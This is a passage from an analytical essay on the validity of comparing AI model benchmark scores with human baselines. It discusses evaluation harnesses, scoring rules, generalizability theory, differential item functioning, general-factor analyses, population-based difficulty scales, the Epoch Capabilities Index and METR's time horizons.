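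With either harness, Astra is much better at these games than GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8% with the Standard harness. Both of Astra's main scores are also above OpenAI's 48% estimate for the average tester, but that estimate is for the public games. ARC Prize tested Astra on a different set, and has described the public games as easier in one document and harder in another. Matching the human baseline requires a score near 100%, which Astra reached only with the Provider Adapter. At maximum effort with that adapter, it used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels.

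OpenAI's launch table lists Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores come from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that this comparison spread widely and that TNW had published it too. When both models use the Standard harness, the gain is about 55 points rather than 92.

The ranking of models may also depend on the harness. Claude Opus 5 scores 30.2% with the Standard harness, less than half of Astra's score. But Strands Agents says that Opus 5 reached 99.95% with its open-source harness, and TNW reports that Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness from Nvidia. These results need independent confirmation on games that the harness designers had not seen. If they are confirmed, both models score near the maximum when each has a favourable harness, and the benchmark can no longer show which is better.

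### Changing what counts as success

The scoring rule can matter as much as the harness. For OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a system can operate a computer, OpenAI reports a "partial score" that gives credit for unfinished tasks. Astra scored 72.6%, Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7%. A company that wants to leave a system unsupervised may care more about how many tasks it finishes.

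Suppose system A finishes 50 of 100 tasks and makes no progress on the rest, while system B completes 80% of every task but finishes none. B leads 80% to 50% with partial scoring, but A leads 50% to 0% if only finished tasks count. *VISTA* reports both scores for one of its game benchmarks, so readers can use the one that suits their purpose. A human baseline for OSWorld would need the same scoring rule as the systems, because an office clerk who often leaves tasks almost finished would look much better under partial scoring.

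Scores reported under the same benchmark name may come from different tests. OpenAI says its Claude figures for OSWorld use the official settings rather than the modified tasks and grading that Anthropic used in its report on Claude Fable 5.1.

Choosing the best of several results can change a close ranking. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, OpenAI reports 57.9% for Astra and 55.8% for Claude Fable 5.1, and says that its scores are the highest at any effort setting. If a model had six equally good settings, and random variation in each score had a standard deviation of two points, the highest of the six scores would average about 2.5 points above the model's true level, which is more than Astra's 2.1-point lead.

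TNW reports that published results can also change after a launch. Fortune compared saved copies of OpenAI's announcement and found that results on five measures had changed. Claude Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath, for example, went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the version of the model, the harness and the run. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI suggested that companies say what changed whenever they revise a figure.

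An automatic check can also be wrong. SWE-bench Verified gives systems real programming problems and runs tests on the code they write, but OpenAI's audit found that some of these tests reject correct solutions. Like the wrong answer keys in SuperGLUE, such tests can lower a human baseline and favour a model that saw the expected answer during training.

Checks can also be too lenient. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a review of ten benchmarks for AI agents in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of a set of airline booking tasks. Some tasks in such benchmarks have no valid booking to make, so leaving everything unchanged counts as correct. A system that scored 45% on those tasks would beat the agent that did nothing by only seven points.

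### Asking the same simple question again

In November 2026, Google DeepMind published a benchmark that tests whether models consistently get easy questions right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes its 544 prompts, which are arranged in families of four closely related versions. One prompt asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a picture of a neon sign. Another asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The designers chose questions that are easy to explain, straightforward to solve and surprising for a leading model to get wrong.

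Of the 18 models tested, the five best answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When a family counted as solved if any try was right, all five scored 100%. When every try had to be right, they averaged 85.8%, with individual scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between these two scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

Much of the drop follows from the stricter rule. A model that has a 97% chance of answering each of four questions correctly, with independent errors, gets all four right about 88.5% of the time (0.97⁴). The top models' 85.8% therefore does not show that rewording confuses them.

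The same arithmetic applies to people. Someone who miscounts the mugs or misreads a letter once in 33 questions would also solve only about 88.5% of the families. Kelly and colleagues describe the questions as easy for people, but someone who finds each question easy could still get one of the four in a family wrong. A comparison with people would have to test them on whole families under the strict rule.

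Errors in visual perception made up 73% of the remaining wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with these errors than with errors involving text and symbols. A user who mainly works with images would not see this weakness in a single average.

### Several sources of error at once

Real evaluations combine many of these choices. Caban divides agent testing into three stages: writing the tasks, simulating the users an agent talks to, and judging the results. In one study he cites, changing the language model that played the customer shifted an agent's success rate on shop-assistant tasks by up to nine percentage points. Agents also did worse with simulated customers than with real people on hard tasks, and better on moderately difficult ones.

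Caban argues that the losses multiply. If the three stages preserve 70%, 80% and 75% of the "valid signal", then the final score preserves at most 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 42%. He presents this as a heuristic, not a theorem. A serious difficulty is that nobody has a unit for "valid signal", so it is unclear what losing 30% of it would mean. He also could not put a number on the judging stage for any benchmark he applied the model to. For 26 of the 55 papers he surveyed, he found no measure of agreement between judges that corrects for chance.

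His general warning still holds because a benchmark can have careful judges but poorly simulated customers. Agreement among the judges would then show only that they saw the same distorted conversations.

### Generalizability theory

Psychologists have a better-defined way to combine sources of error, called generalizability theory. Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed it in the 1960s and early 1970s. Psychologists use it to divide the variance in scores (the average squared distance from the mean) among its sources and to calculate how reliable a different test design would be.

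Suppose that evaluators test many AI systems on the same items with several harnesses, counting a right answer as 100 and a wrong one as 0. They estimate these variances, which are invented:

| Source of variation | What it means | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Some systems are better overall | 40 |
| System by harness | A harness suits some systems better than others | 20 |
| System by item | A system is unusually good or bad at certain items | 600 |
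| Residual | Everything else, including luck from run to run | 900 |

Only the variance of 40 reflects the differences that a general leaderboard is meant to show. If every system answers the same *n*ᵢ items with the same *n*ₕ harnesses, the generalizability coefficient is:

coefficient = 40 / (40 + 20/*n*ₕ + 600/*n*ᵢ + 900/(*n*ₕ × *n*ᵢ))

A coefficient of 1 means that score differences contain no error, and 0 means that they are all error. Averaging over more items reduces the last two terms, but only adding harnesses reduces the system-by-harness term.

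| Design | Answers per system | Error variance | Coefficient | Chance of ranking two systems correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 items, one harness | 200 | 20 + 3 + 4.5 = 27.5 | 0.59 | 75% |
| 2,000 items, one harness | 2,000 | 20 + 0.3 + 0.45 = 20.75 | 0.66 | 78% |
| 200 items, five harnesses | 1,000 | 4 + 3 + 0.9 = 7.9 | 0.84 | 90% |

The last column assumes that one system is truly five points better than the other and that the errors follow a bell curve. Using ten times as many items barely improves the ranking, because even an unlimited number could not raise the coefficient above 40/60, or 0.67. Using five harnesses improves it much more, with half as many answers as the 2,000-item design.

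A leaderboard with thousands of items and one harness can therefore have a very small margin of error and still rank systems badly, because the usual margin covers how scores would change with other items but not with another harness. In this example, the evaluators should fund more harnesses before they write more items. The harnesses must also differ in substance, since testing five versions of one prompt reveals little about how the systems would do with other tools or memory.

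Allowing each developer to choose its own harness adds another source of error. Some harnesses are better for every system, and this advantage affects the ranking only when systems use different harnesses. If differences in the general quality of harnesses add a variance of 30, the coefficient for 200 items and one harness per system falls from 0.59 to 40/97.5, or 0.41.

The general quality of a harness affects how systems compare with a human baseline, even when all systems share the harness. A harness that adds ten points to every system's score leaves their order unchanged, but it may move several of them past the human baseline, which stays the same because people do not use the harness. A design that ranks systems well may therefore be poor at showing which of them exceed people.

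Whether the system-by-harness variance counts as error depends on what the evaluators want to know. A company that has already chosen its harness wants to know which system works best with it, so the variance of 20 is part of what the company wants to measure. The coefficient for 200 items is then (40 + 20)/67.5, or 0.89. The data are therefore quite reliable for this company, but much less so for a claim about systems in general. ARC Prize's two harnesses raise the same issue, because a developer who will use OpenAI's memory features has little reason to consult the Standard score.

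Estimating these variances requires testing several systems on the same items with several harnesses. ARC Prize's table for Astra covers two harnesses but only one model, so it cannot show how much harnesses change the ranking of models. Evaluators who cannot run a full study can still publish a score for each set of conditions instead of a single figure. METR, which measures AI capabilities, did this with its three values for GPT-5.6 Sol.

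### Does the best configuration reveal the true capability?

A developer might reply that averaging over harnesses is a mistake. A model that fails because its harness discards its reasoning has not lost its ability, just as a chess player who loses while blindfolded has not become worse at chess. On this view, evaluators should find the configuration that gives a system its highest score and report that score as its capability.

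The reply is right about claims that a model can do something, since a single suitable set of conditions is enough to show this, as Harding and Sharadin's definition of capability implies. Astra's score of 99.9% shows that it can learn these games when it retains its earlier reasoning, and the lower score does not refute this. For the same reason, evaluators who want to know whether a model could help with a cyberattack should look for the harness that makes it most effective, since an attacker will do the same.

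But the "best configuration" has to exclude harnesses that supply the answers. ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying moves that people had recorded. Any model would score 100% with it, even one that cannot play at all, so the score would not measure the model's capability. Harnesses with hints about the rules, search programs written for grids, or instructions that suit only some games fall between a replay of human moves and a general memory feature. Evaluators have to decide which of these only remove an obstacle, as in the dispute over analogy puzzles.

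The best score found so far may also be far from the best possible. In June 2026, before OpenAI published its two settings, anyone reporting the best known score for GPT-5.6 Sol would have given too low a figure. If one company spends months improving its harness and another spends a week, the gap between their best scores partly reflects that difference in time.

A model's best score also poorly predicts how it will perform for users who work under other conditions. A hospital that uses a model through its own software needs to know how well the model performs with that software and how often it fails.

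A developer that compares a system in its best configuration with people should also consider the best configuration for people. ARC-AGI-3's human participants played each game for the first time, without notes, and the official baseline is the median successful player's performance. The designers also recorded the fewest actions any first-time player needed on each level, and estimated the minimum for someone who already knows the rules. Both figures are harder to beat than the official baseline. A model's best score against the official baseline shows that it can match the median successful player, but a developer would need one of the stricter figures to claim that the model surpassed the best people can do.

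## Statistical analyses that put people and models on one scale

If a student and a chatbot each get 17 of 20 chemistry questions right, their scores may still reflect different abilities. To compare them on one scale, researchers need measurement invariance, the condition that a test relates to the same ability in the same way in both groups. For a question with a right answer, this means that a person and a model of equal ability have the same chance of answering correctly. Models may still do better on average, and they should if they know more chemistry than students.

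### Two questions that students find equally easy

*Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski et al., 2026) compared 931 high-school students with six chatbots on a 22-question chemistry test. Each chatbot took the test 20 times. The average scores were close, at about 71% for the students and 76% for the chatbots, but success rates on individual questions often differed greatly.

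| | Students | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Question 7 | 96.8% | 66.7% |
| Question 8 | 96.8% | 99.0% |

The same total score can support different predictions for a student and a chatbot. On a test with ten questions like question 7 and ten like question 8, a student who scores 17 out of 20 has probably spread her three mistakes over both kinds, so she should get about 85% on a new test of either kind. A chatbot with the same score has probably made nearly all its mistakes on questions like question 7, so it should get about 71% on a new test of that kind and 99% on the other.

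Psychologists call this differential item functioning. It occurs when test-takers from two groups have the same overall ability but different chances of answering an item correctly. In the Rasch model, question 7 has one difficulty for students and another for chatbots. Test designers normally look for such items to find unfair questions, such as a mathematics problem whose complicated wording disadvantages people still learning the language.

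To check an item, researchers group test-takers by their score on all the other items and compare the two populations' results on that item within each group. Suppose that among test-takers who got 14 to 16 of the other items right, 90% of students and 60% of chatbots answer item 7 correctly. The odds of a correct answer are 9 for students and 1.5 for chatbots, so the odds ratio is 6. The Mantel–Haenszel method combines these ratios across the score groups. Zeinfeld and colleagues class a combined ratio of 2 or more, in either direction, as a large effect.

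This method flagged 17 of the 22 chemistry questions and 29 of the 40 in a university entrance exam. A second method, based on logistic regression, flagged ten questions in each test. The published lists give opposite directions for some questions. For example, question 7 is a chatbot advantage in one list and a disadvantage in the other. The success rates in the table support the second list.

The analysis is partly circular because it matches students and chatbots by their scores on the other questions. If most of those questions also work differently for the two groups, equal scores are a poor sign of equal ability. The sample of chatbots is also effectively smaller than 120, because the 120 runs came from only six chatbots and are not independent. And the chatbots had to read figures and formulas from a PDF file, so some of their mistakes may be due more to misreading these than to weak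 chemistry.

Even so, the correlation between the students' and the chatbots' raw success rates across the 22 questions is only about −0.07. Knowing which questions students found hard would have been almost no help in predicting which ones the chatbots got wrong.

### The case against giving human tests to AI

In a position paper, Tom Sühr and four colleagues argue that evaluators should stop using human tests on AI and develop AI-specific tests instead. They compare the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number even though the robot has no pulse. In their view, designers calibrate a psychological test on a particular population, and its scores lose their meaning outside that population until someone validates the test again.

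Their worked example comes from a personality test. People rate how well "inventive, finds clever ways to do things" describes them, and the test treats the answer as a sign of open-mindedness:

answer = constant + loading × open-mindedness + other influences

The loading measures how strongly the answer reflects the trait. When all the variables have a variance of 1, the square of the loading is the share of the variation in answers that the trait explains. In a sample of 470 people, the loading was 0.60, so open-mindedness explained 36% of the variation. When Sühr and colleagues gave the test to GPT-4 100 times, the loading was 0.25, so the trait explained about 6%.

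The test can be invalid for a model even when the model's average score looks human. Suppose a model answers 4 on a five-point scale to both "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". The scoring reverses the second answer, turning 4 into 2, so the model's average is 3. Human averages on the test's five traits run from 2.89 to 3.66, so a model that agrees with everything can appear to have an ordinary personality.

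Other research on personality and attitudes supports this. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which three models tended to agree with opposite statements, and the five traits did not emerge from their answers as they do from people's. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and morality designed for people. The scores did not match the models' behaviour in practical tasks, and some correlated negatively with it.

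But failures on personality tests are only weak evidence about tests of ability, because personality questions have no correct answers. A model that solves an equation has solved it, whatever trait was responsible. The chemistry results are more relevant, though they come from only six chatbots.

*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) raises a different objection, that human groups from different cultures also often fail tests of measurement invariance. If so, a failure does not show that models are fundamentally unlike people, but it still makes their scores hard to compare with people's, as it would for scores from two countries.

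The argument also applies to comparisons between models. MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. If a developer trains a model to do ten points better on law, its average across all these questions rises by about 8.5 points, compared with about 1.5 for the same improvement in chemistry. Sühr and colleagues see no reason to regard the model that improved in law as having gained more general intelligence, though they accept that leaderboards are useful for ranking models and encouraging competition.

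Their conclusion is too broad if it rules out every use of a human test. A law firm that wants to know whether a system can answer bar exam questions can give it the bar exam. The firm needs measurement invariance if it also assumes that the system can do whatever lawyers with that score can usually do.

### How well human difficulty predicts models' mistakes

A common scale only makes sense if difficulty for people is related to difficulty for models. Romero and colleagues, in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, say that the two are related, given a good measure of difficulty. They cite a 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues of simple tasks such as addition and anagrams. As the tasks became harder by a measure that also predicted people's mistakes, the models' success rate fell along a smooth S-shaped curve.

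Other comparisons show a weaker relation. *HUME* (2025) tested people and models on tasks that involve judging the meaning of texts in several languages. Across 19 combinations of task and language, the rank correlation between human and model performance was 0.52. *RIDE* (2025) estimated the difficulty of 2,000 mathematics questions from the answers of 35 models. These estimates had a rank correlation of 0.34 with difficulty levels that people had assigned. Given two questions with different human ratings, the one rated harder would also be harder for the models a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

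The range of difficulty probably explains part of the disagreement. Both people and models make more mistakes adding twelve-digit numbers than two-digit ones. The questions in a single exam vary less in difficulty, so the topic, the wording or a diagram may matter more than difficulty does.

Even a perfect rank correlation would not establish measurement invariance. Suppose people get 90%, 60% and 20% on three questions and a model gets 99%, 98% and 97%. The order is the same, but people's scores fall by 70 points while the model's fall by only two. Human difficulty can therefore help predict roughly where models will start to fail, even if it doesn't put people and models on the same scale.

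### One factor behind many benchmarks

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. He attributed this to a single underlying quantity, *g*, or general intelligence. Several researchers have looked for something similar in AI models. Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found one dominant factor that accounted for about 66% of the variance, according to Krakauer. They preferred the term "achievement" to "intelligence", and compared the factor to acquired knowledge.

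Krakauer collected published scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released from 2019 to 2025, but only 42% of the possible model-benchmark pairs had a score. Nineteen of the models had scores on all five core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. He used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmarks that captures the most variation between models. This combination, called the first component, accounted for 90% of the variance, compared with 40% to 60% in typical studies of people.

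These percentages depend on how strongly the benchmarks correlate. If every pair of *K* benchmarks has the same correlation *r*, and *r* is not negative, the first component's share is:

share = (1 + (*K* − 1) × *r*) / *K*

With five unrelated benchmarks, the share is 20%, not zero. A share of 90% requires correlations of about 0.875.

The strength of the first component does not show what it measures. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that if all benchmarks correlate equally strongly, there is little reason to say that mathematics benchmarks measure mathematics in particular. Sühr and colleagues suggest that the common element might be a combination of model size and amount of training data.

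Finding a dominant factor in both people and models would not show that it was the same factor. Researchers would also have to check that each test relates to the factor in the same way in both groups, a check that GPT-4 failed on the personality question.

### Why successive models are not a sampled population

When psychologists study *g*, they try to test a sample of people from a population. AI developers release models in sequence and design each one to improve on the last, so any two benchmarks will correlate across the whole series. Treating that correlation as evidence of a similar general factor in models can be misleading.

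| Year | Model | Programming | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 30% | 40% |
| 1 | B | 40% | 30% |
| 2 | C | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | D | 60% | 50% |
| 3 | E | 70% | 80% |
| 3 | F | 80% | 70% |

Within each year, the model that scores higher on programming scores lower on knowledge. Yet across all six models, the correlation between the two scores is 0.83, and the first component accounts for about 91% of the variance. After subtracting each year's average, the correlation is −1.

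Krakauer made a similar correction by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysing how far each model scored above or below it. In his data, the correlations remained positive, averaging 0.71, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Progress across the field therefore explains only part of the common factor.

The correction removes only a steady trend over time. At any given time, developers offer both large, expensive models and small, cheap ones, and the large ones tend to be better at most things. Models also learn from overlapping collections of text, and companies train with well-known benchmarks in mind. Adding more models does not necessarily help. Sühr and colleagues note that a public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of them adapted from a few originals. Models adapted from the same original are not independent subjects.

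Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened as companies have specialised. Its share was 92% among models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among models from April to September 2024. Each figure comes from only seven models. With so few, an observed correlation of 0.71 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.95. Krakauer acknowledges that a second factor, which might separate reasoning from recall, did not pass his statistical test.

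### Building a scale from what tasks demand

An alternative approach rates the tasks before measuring anyone who attempts them. In ADeLe, a framework published in 2025, a language model uses written criteria to rate each item from 0 to 5 on 18 dimensions. These include verbal comprehension, logical reasoning, attention, five kinds of knowledge, and "volume", which reflects how long a competent person needs for the task. This requires no test-takers, so evaluators can rate a new benchmark on the day it appears. However, the ratings do not show how many people could reach a given level.

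Romero and colleagues try to supply this by tying the levels to the success rate of the world's population. In the simpler form of their scale, an item's level is:

level = −log_*B*(*p*)

Here *p* is the share of people in the world who would answer correctly, and *B* is the base. If the base is 10, each additional level makes success ten times rarer. Everyone can answer an item at level 0, one person in ten at level 1, and one in 100 at level 2.

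One of their items comes from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. It gives the formula *n*/*P* = 140, where *n* is a man's steps per minute and *P* is the length of his pace in metres. Bernard's pace is 0.80 metres, and students have to find his walking speed. He takes 140 × 0.80, or 112, steps a minute, so he walks 89.6 metres a minute, or about 5.4 kilometres an hour. Only 19% of students solved it.

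If 19% were also the world's success rate, the level would be −log₁₀(0.19), or 0.72. But the paper also gives the mapping as log_*B*(√*B*/*p*), which adds half a level and makes the result 1.22. The two forms give the same gap between any two items but different ratios. An item that 3.6% of people can answer is at level 1.44 in the first form, which is twice 0.72, and at 1.94 in the second, which is about 1.6 times 1.22. Romero and colleagues describe their levels as a ratio scale, which would require them to choose one form and justify its zero point.

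A question can have a low success rate because it is difficult or because few people have had the chance to learn the answer. Very few people can name the streets of a particular village, so that question would have a high level, even though the village's residents would find it easy. A high level on knowledge questions may therefore show that a system knows unusual facts, rather than that it can do something most people would find difficult even after preparation.

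### Estimating how the world would do

Nobody has given these items to a representative sample of the world's population, so Romero and colleagues use a language model to estimate what share of that population would succeed. They give the model the item, the success rate in a known group, and descriptions of that group and of the world's population. The model has to allow for age, schooling, forgetting, health and language, and reply with a percentage.

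They checked the method on tests where they already knew the whole sample's success rate. They told five language models how one subgroup, such as older participants or students in one country, had done on an item, and asked them to estimate the rate for the whole sample. The natural comparison is to use the subgroup's rate as the estimate. The table shows both approaches for ICAR, a public test of reasoning, and TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science.

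| Test | Average error, figure unchanged | Average error, language models | Correlation, figure unchanged | Correlation, language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAR | 6.8 points | 3.0 to 4.3 points | 0.95 | 0.92 to 0.98 |
| TIMSS | 12.9 points | 12.1 to 16.4 points | 0.83 | 0.53 to 0.71 |

On ICAR, the best language model more than halved the error. On TIMSS, two of the five models had slightly smaller errors than the unchanged figure, three had larger ones, and all five preserved the order of the items less well. The comparison is approximate because the averages cover different selections of groups and items, but it gives little reason to use a language model for TIMSS.

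The check is also easier than the real task, because the subgroup is part of the sample whose result the model has to estimate. If women make up two-thirds of a sample and get 60% while men get 54%, the whole sample gets 58%, so using the women's figure as the estimate would be off by only two points. Fifteen-year-old students are a far smaller and less typical part of the world's population.

The models' estimates of the world's success rate on TIMSS items varied widely. DeepSeek-V3.1's estimates differed from the students' actual results by an average of 9 percentage points, and the other four models' by 43 to 45 points. If all five models estimated rates for the same items, DeepSeek's estimates must have differed from each of the others' by at least 34 points on average. The world's true success rates are unknown, so these gaps don't measure the models' errors. An item that 50% of people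 can answer is at level 0.30, and one that 16% can answer is at level 0.80, so a 34-point difference due only to the choice of language model could move an item by half a level.

The errors also follow a geographical pattern. In the TIMSS check, the correlation between estimated and actual success rates was about 0.59 for a group of countries that included the United States, England and Australia, but about 0.02 for a group that included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. Romero and colleagues interpret this as sensitivity to cultural distance rather than random failure. They may be right, but the pattern is a serious weakness in a method for estimating a world norm, since most people live outside the English-speaking countries where the method works best.

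### What one level means on different dimensions

Romero and colleagues also used the estimated success rates to test whether a step between levels represents the same increase in difficulty across dimensions. For each dimension, they selected the items on which it had the highest rating and fitted a line to the average difficulty at each level. The slope gives the base, the factor by which success becomes rarer with each level.

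| Dimension | Fitted base | Success at level 4 compared with level 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | About 33,000 times rarer |
| Knowledge | 5 | About 130 times rarer |
| Comprehension | 1.6 | About 4 times rarer |

They describe the base for comprehension as about 1, although it is 1.60 in their detailed results. A base of exactly 1 would mean that people found higher-level items no harder than lower-level ones. On these figures, a system at level 4 for comprehension is much less exceptional than one at level 4 for volume, so a chart that shows both as "4" is misleading.

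The bases are uncertain. Each line passes through at most five averages, there were few hard items, and the success rates came from language models. For the ability to understand other people's beliefs and feelings, the slope was negative, which would mean items with higher ratings were easier. Romero and colleagues attribute this to the small number of items. The fits are good evidence that no single base suits every dimension, but not that 32 is the right base for volume.

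### Language models as a substitute for people

Trying out new test questions on people is also expensive, so some test designers ask a language model to take the test as if it were a student. *Leveraging LLM-Respondents for Item Evaluation* (2024) found that item statistics from GPT-3.5's answers had a rank correlation of 0.87 with those from people's answers, compared with 0.78 for GPT-4, a stronger model. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) found that most correlations were low and that some models were more confident of the correct answer when the question was harder for people.

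Progress in AI may make this problem worse, because a model that gets almost everything right makes few mistakes that could show what people find difficult. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) describes a study of a Brazilian exam with 1,031 questions, in which ten language models consistently underestimated the difficulty. Other designers ask a model to judge how hard a question is. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026), all the language models had trouble recognising hard questions, and the newer GPT-5.4 tended to rate questions as easier than they were.

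Romero and colleagues give their models more help than this by including a real success rate from a known group in the prompt. Their ICAR results show that such an adjustment can work when both the groups and the items are similar. Using it to correct for a sample with too many young people would be reasonable. The estimate for the whole world is better treated as a guess until researchers have tested people in several of the countries where the method does badly.

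Because the norm relies on one language model's estimates of human performance, errors in those estimates also change the measured gap between AI and people. If the model underestimates how many people could answer an item, the item is assigned a higher level, and any system that answers it looks further above the human average. Consistent overestimates would make AI look worse.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

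Epoch AI's Capabilities Index avoids human norms by fitting a scale to AI models alone. Its formula is the Rasch model's with a slope, *s*, added for each benchmark. For a model with capability *C* and a benchmark with difficulty *D*, the predicted score is:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*s* × (*C* − *D*)))

Epoch AI chooses the values that bring the predictions as close as possible to the models' actual scores. Models do not all have to take the same benchmarks. If A and B share one benchmark, and B and C share another, A and C can be compared through B's results.

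The zero point is arbitrary, as in the Rasch model. The unit is also arbitrary, because doubling every capability and difficulty and halving the slopes leaves every prediction unchanged. Epoch AI fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models.

How much a lead on the index raises a model's predicted score depends on the benchmark's slope. If one model is predicted to score 50%, a model ten index points ahead is predicted to score about 73% when the slope is 0.1 per point, and about 62% when it is 0.05.

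The index also assumes that one number is enough to describe a model. This works well when models improve at everything together, which is the pattern that produces a large first factor. A model that is excellent at programming but poor at vision gets a value in between, which may predict neither ability well. Romero and colleagues object to such scales because the population of models changes quickly, whereas the world's population is a steadier reference. But Epoch AI can check its predictions against real scores, which nobody can yet do for an estimate of how the whole world would perform.

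To mark "human level" on the index, Epoch AI would have to treat people as another model. Suppose a group of people scores 50% on a science benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and 90% on a set of visual puzzles with a difficulty of 155, and both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1. The science result puts the group at 140 on the index, and the puzzle result puts it at about 177. The group scores higher on the puzzles than on the science questions, while models score lower, so where "human level" fell would depend on which benchmark Epoch AI used.

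## Studies of working time and professional work

Epoch AI's index has no obvious way to include people, but the research organisation METR measures each task's difficulty by how long people take to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

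### From working time to a time horizon

The calculation has three steps:

1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR records how long the successful ones take. The task's length is the geometric mean of their times. If two people take one hour and four hours, the length is √(1 × 4), or two hours.
2. An AI system attempts the same tasks, about eight times each.
3. METR fits a curve to the system's successes and failures and reads off the length at which the curve passes 50%.

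The curve is logistic:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β* × (log *h* − log *t*)))

Here *t* is the task's length, *h* is the system's horizon and *β* is the steepness of the curve. This is the Rasch formula with a slope for each system, except that people's working time determines the difficulty of a task.

Suppose a system gives the results below. The best-fitting curve has a horizon of about one hour and a slope of about 1. With that slope, the odds of success equal the horizon divided by the task's length. They are 4 to 1 on a 15-minute task and 1 to 4 on a four-hour task.

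| People's time | System's success rate | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 95% | 94% |
| 15 minutes | 78% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 52% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 20% |
| 16 hours | 5% | 6% |

The system's 50% horizon is one hour and its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found a similar ratio in real systems, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. A company that needs reliable work therefore cannot hand over every task shorter than the 50% horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a one-hour horizon does not mean that the system works for an hour.

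### Whose working time it is

METR timed professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who had about five years' experience on average. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR paid bonuses for finishing a task and for finishing faster than others. Its own employees did the shortest tasks, which take seconds. For RE-Bench's machine-learning tasks, METR fixed the length at eight hours and used people's scores to decide what counted as success.

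METR excluded failed attempts when it calculated how long tasks take people. Suppose five people try a task. One finishes in two hours, one finishes in eight, and three give up after eight. The recorded length is four hours, the geometric mean of the two successful times, although most of the group could not do the task in eight. A system that succeeds is then credited with a shorter task than it completed. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this bias, which is worst for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. They excluded the failures partly because people gave up for reasons that would not affect a machine, such as boredom or the chance to earn more on another task.

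In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks. Of these, 31 would take people at least eight hours, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. The revision changed the time horizons of existing models. GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, mainly because of the new selection of tasks and chance variation between runs.

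Familiarity with the work can matter even more than skill. Kwa and colleagues gave real problems from one of METR's own software projects to outside contractors and to the maintainers, the staff who looked after the code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. One problem took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 93 minutes.

The AI models' success rates fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'. The comparison covered only about half a dozen problems, but it suggests that a time horizon describes work by a capable newcomer. If the same ratio held for every task, a 12-hour horizon in contractors' time would be between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours in maintainers' time. METR designed most of its tasks to need little background, so the difference should usually be smaller.

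Multiplying every human time by the same factor changes all the time horizons but not how quickly they double. The choice of whose times are measured therefore affects METR's trend less than it affects a claim such as "this model can do a day's work".

### Human time as a unit of difficulty

The trend depends on METR's assumption that equal ratios of human time represent equal steps in difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems by estimating from the data how human time converts into AI difficulty. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and the relation was close to METR's assumption elsewhere. A system can therefore go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

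The time a task takes people also doesn't capture differences between kinds of task. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) describes human time as a common measure for very different tasks, and takes METR's clear trend as a sign that it measures something real. But it also notes that AI systems struggle with some simple spatial problems and quickly do other things that would take people an extremely long time. An average over software tasks gives little information about performance on either kind of task.

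Comparison is also difficult because people do not succeed at every task. Although participants were paid for up to eight hours per task, Kwa and colleagues got a human horizon of only about 1.5 hours when they applied their method to the people they had timed. They consider this figure artificially low because the payment rules encouraged people to give up early.

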